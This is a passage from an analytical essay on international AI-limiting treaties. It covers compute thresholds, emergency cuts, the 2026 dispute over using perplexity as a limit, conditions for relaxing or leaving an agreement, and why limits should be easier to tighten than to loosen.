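If losing a necessary cut would be ten times as harmful as keeping an unnecessary one, this holds whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Anyone who shares the drafters' view of the danger should therefore prefer the third rule to the one they wrote. The drafters may have judged that neither power would sign a treaty under which an official could impose a limit that its rival could then make permanent. As a compromise, an emergency cut could last six months, giving governments time to examine the evidence.

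A 30-day period suits sudden discoveries better than steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of normal progress. Steady gains of threefold a year would loosen a compute limit by only about 10 percent in 30 days. Ordinary updates or a schedule fixed in advance would have to handle these steady gains.

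### Limits that become too low to check

Even instant updates would not keep a compute threshold useful indefinitely. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit.

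Inspectors could not enforce such limits. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is already a compromise. *Article II* of the book's treaty uses the same figure, and a note to the article describes it as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe.

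The 2025 draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well. In training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Unlike a list of banned methods, this list excludes new methods until someone adds them, so a delay in updating it mostly deprives developers of useful techniques and does not create danger. But someone still has to recognise a new method in a developer's code, and the list does not apply to smaller runs.

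The draft's rule for counting operations should also last longer than the Wassenaar formula for computer performance, which ignored calculations on short numbers. The draft's rule counts either the total operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would not be allowed more operations, because each would still count as one.

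The emergency power seems much less useful for cluster sizes than for training runs. A developer can cancel a planned training run in a day, but the draft gives governments 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. If the Director-General halved the limit from 16 chips to eight, and owners of the newly covered clusters had the same 120 days to move them, the change would expire long before that deadline.

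### When the limits may be raised

Both drafts deal mostly with keeping limits strict, but governments would also want to know when they could loosen them. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, such as a research field that has been solving problems in controlling AI for years, and expert consensus that its methods work. They leave the details open to debate.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered cases where one state wants to leave early.

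He judges possible conditions by whether they track the real risk, leave states enough control, are easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. Tracking the real risk often conflicts with being easy to verify. "AI is safe to develop" is the right condition, but nobody could verify it, while a fixed date is easy to check. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy a condition on paper without making their systems safer.

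Finke recommends setting limits for a fixed term and deciding later what should follow. An organisation set up at the start would use the term to work out the conditions for safe development, so governments could sign without agreeing on what would make AI safe. But developers who expected the limits to end could prepare for a burst of activity as soon as the term ended. A fixed limit would also become less restrictive if training a given model came to need less compute, so even a treaty designed to relax its limits slowly would need a way to tighten them. For example, if the compute needed fell threefold a year, a training run at the limit after five years could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start.

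He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period would be shorter than those in roughly 70 percent of the 86 international agreements examined in an earlier study.

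That reasoning depends on the limit, which Finke assumes is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Reaching a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a much smaller facility, which an outsider could build faster, so the same argument would support an even shorter notice period. But short notice also gives the remaining members less time to respond to a departure. With the United States and China as the main parties, this lack of time seems the more serious problem, because a departure by either would probably end the agreement.

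The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025 would rely less on fixed limits. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The threshold would decide only who needed an audit, so a low one would be less burdensome than under a ban. The institutes would have to make the hard decisions, and they would need a rule for cases where the American and Chinese institutes disagreed.

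Technology could shorten the last stage of an update. In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had computed or enforce rules on it. They argue that governments should monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds for deciding which chips need oversight. Their options for updating the rules the chips enforce include updates that expire, approval by consensus or supermajority, and a baseline set of rules to fall back on.

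Such chips could apply a new limit without waiting for 30 governments to change their regulations. They would also make the fallback rules far more important. When a treaty update lapses, officials can argue about which rules now apply and companies can wait for an answer, but a chip must either run or refuse the next calculation. Governments could also no longer quietly ignore an update, so they would probably demand a stronger veto before accepting the chips.

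Existing AI institutions could not do much of this work. An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI convention needs the acceptance of every party, and the convention contains no compute threshold to adjust. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 has 40 members, who serve as individuals. They can assess evidence and report every year, but their reports cannot prescribe policy and do not cover military uses. The panel could tell governments that training had become more efficient, but it could not start an update or recommend a new limit.

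### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about what a limit should measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures with the proposal.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is another way of writing the same thing:

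perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. A better model would give it a higher probability, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

The main advantage of a perplexity limit for a treaty is that it accounts for gains in efficiency. If a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a perplexity of 4 from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³, a compute threshold of 10²⁴ becomes ten times too loose, but a perplexity limit of 4 is as strict as before. Developers can also measure loss during training and stop before they reach the limit.

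On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build better AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, but the proposal includes no procedure for changing the limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it also does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

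Kaplan (2026) replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival developer, published Anthropic's loss figures too. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at a task. Loss measures only pretraining, the initial training on text that comes before reinforcement learning.

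The published figures support his first point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning.

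But a treaty that ignored pretraining would also have gone out of date. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned in January 2025 that laws based on training scale relied on a method that might be "hitting a wall". That was a fair reading of the evidence, but OpenAI's pretraining results began to improve rapidly again with GPT-5.3. The most useful measure changed twice in about three years, roughly the interval between review conferences in the book's treaty.

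Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives any word with a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but a developer could try a milder one. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 learned to give 1 percent of words a probability of one in a billion. Its perplexity would rise to about 4.9, and it might lose very little ability if those words were rare.

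Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because models divide text into pieces differently and developers test them on different material. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. That may be true for American companies, but it would be harder in a treaty with China. A test mainly in English would probably make American models look closer to the limit than equally capable Chinese ones, so each government would have a reason to argue about the choice of texts.

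Larsen and colleagues also warn of an overhang, meaning progress that builds up while a limit prevents developers from using it. If training methods improved threefold a year during a two-year limit, developers could make a ninefold jump in efficiency on the day it ended. They still favour a perplexity limit, as a baseline that the companies could amend when they found loopholes, but would prefer to limit research on better algorithms too.

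Other proposals measure the work inside companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the compute a company spends on making its models more capable. Their definition includes some harmless work, because a company would otherwise relabel its research to avoid the limit. Such a limit would cover pretraining and reinforcement learning, but inspectors would need to understand what thousands of employees and AI agents were doing.

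No single measure in this dispute seems good enough for a treaty. Perplexity would be a useful second trigger alongside a compute threshold, since it would catch efficient pretraining that the threshold missed. Reinforcement learning would still need to be covered by a capability test or a limit on research compute. The body that updated the numbers would also need some power to replace a measure, but governments would probably insist on approving a replacement themselves, for the same reasons that Wassenaar's members were slow to change their formula.

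### Changes that favour one side

A change to a number can look neutral and still shift power between rivals, as the 1997 missile defence statements showed. Suppose only American developers know the new training method from the earlier example, which makes compute ten times as productive. The table shows the largest legal training run in each country, measured by the FLOP it would have needed at the old efficiency.

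| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| After the discovery | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| After a tenfold cut in the limit | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

The cut returns the United States to where it started and leaves China ten times worse off. China might therefore refuse to extend an emergency cut made in response to an American discovery, and it would have a reasonable case even if the cut made the world safer.

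One answer is to restrict the method instead of changing the number. If the technical body excluded the new technique from its approved list, both countries would return to 10²⁴. The emergency power does not mention that list, so drafters should probably add it. The body could also pause a whole class of training runs if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. Either step would require inspectors to identify the method, and describing it to China might reveal the advantage the United States wanted to protect.

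The limit on further training of older models could be just as contentious. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The country with the best of these models when the treaty took effect would gain most from a higher limit and lose most from a lower one.

A veto also favors a government that benefits from delay. If one country has a large run ready and the old limit allows it, every week without an update helps that country. The usual reply is that the two powers will deal with each other for years, so a government that blocks a reasonable change can expect the same treatment later. The inspectors' power to refuse individual runs makes the threat of retaliation stronger than it was in the nuclear commissions. The threat is weaker if one side believes a few more months would give it a decisive lead, because that side would then care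 little about later rounds. Agreeing on a schedule of cuts when the treaty is signed would help, because neither government could then stop the next cut without the other's consent.

### Evidence in developers' hands

An updating body needs to know when training has become more efficient, and developers are usually the first to find out. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, their agreement still allowed METR to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. The same right would be a sensible minimum for a treaty body, but a government asked to accept a stricter limit would probably want more than a description of the missing evidence.

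Scher and colleagues would give inspectors much more access. A developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to provide all its training code and supervised access to all its training data, and the technical body could refuse the run if this access was insufficient. The book's treaty requires much the same access but keeps information about lawful runs inside the agency. That protects companies better but makes it harder for the United States and China to check the agency's case for an update.

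Inspectors would learn little from this about secret projects or runs too small to report, so the body might miss some of the most important efficiency gains when they first appear. It would need other ways to learn of them, such as interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, both of which the 2025 draft includes.

Companies may share more than governments expect. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures within two weeks of each other, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But both companies chose what to publish, and neither faced a stricter limit as a direct result. A developer whose data could trigger a stricter limit would have a much stronger reason to delay or dispute the data.

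### Different rules for tightening and loosening

A limit that is too strict delays useful models, but governments can loosen it later. If a limit is too loose, a developer may train a dangerous model before anyone tightens it, and tightening it afterwards would not remove that model. This is a good reason to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen, much as the original Montreal Protocol made its main cut in CFCs harder to cancel than to deepen.

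The AI drafts do not do this consistently. The book's treaty requires a larger majority for an exception than for a general increase in the limit. In the 2025 draft, either power can veto a change in either direction, and an emergency cut ends if the two powers disagree.

A stricter rule for loosening limits could discourage governments from tightening them, for fear that one rival could then keep a tighter limit in place for decades. Finke notes that some people might work to preserve restrictions even after AI had become safe to develop. A government could also veto loosening to hold back a competitor, just as it could veto tightening to protect its own lead.

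Drafters could reduce both problems by letting a small group tighten a limit for a fixed period and requiring broader agreement to make the change permanent or to raise the limit above its original level. A six-month period would allow several rounds of talks between two governments. It would also be short enough for a country to bear a mistaken cut without leaving the treaty, provided the Director-General could not simply renew the cut.
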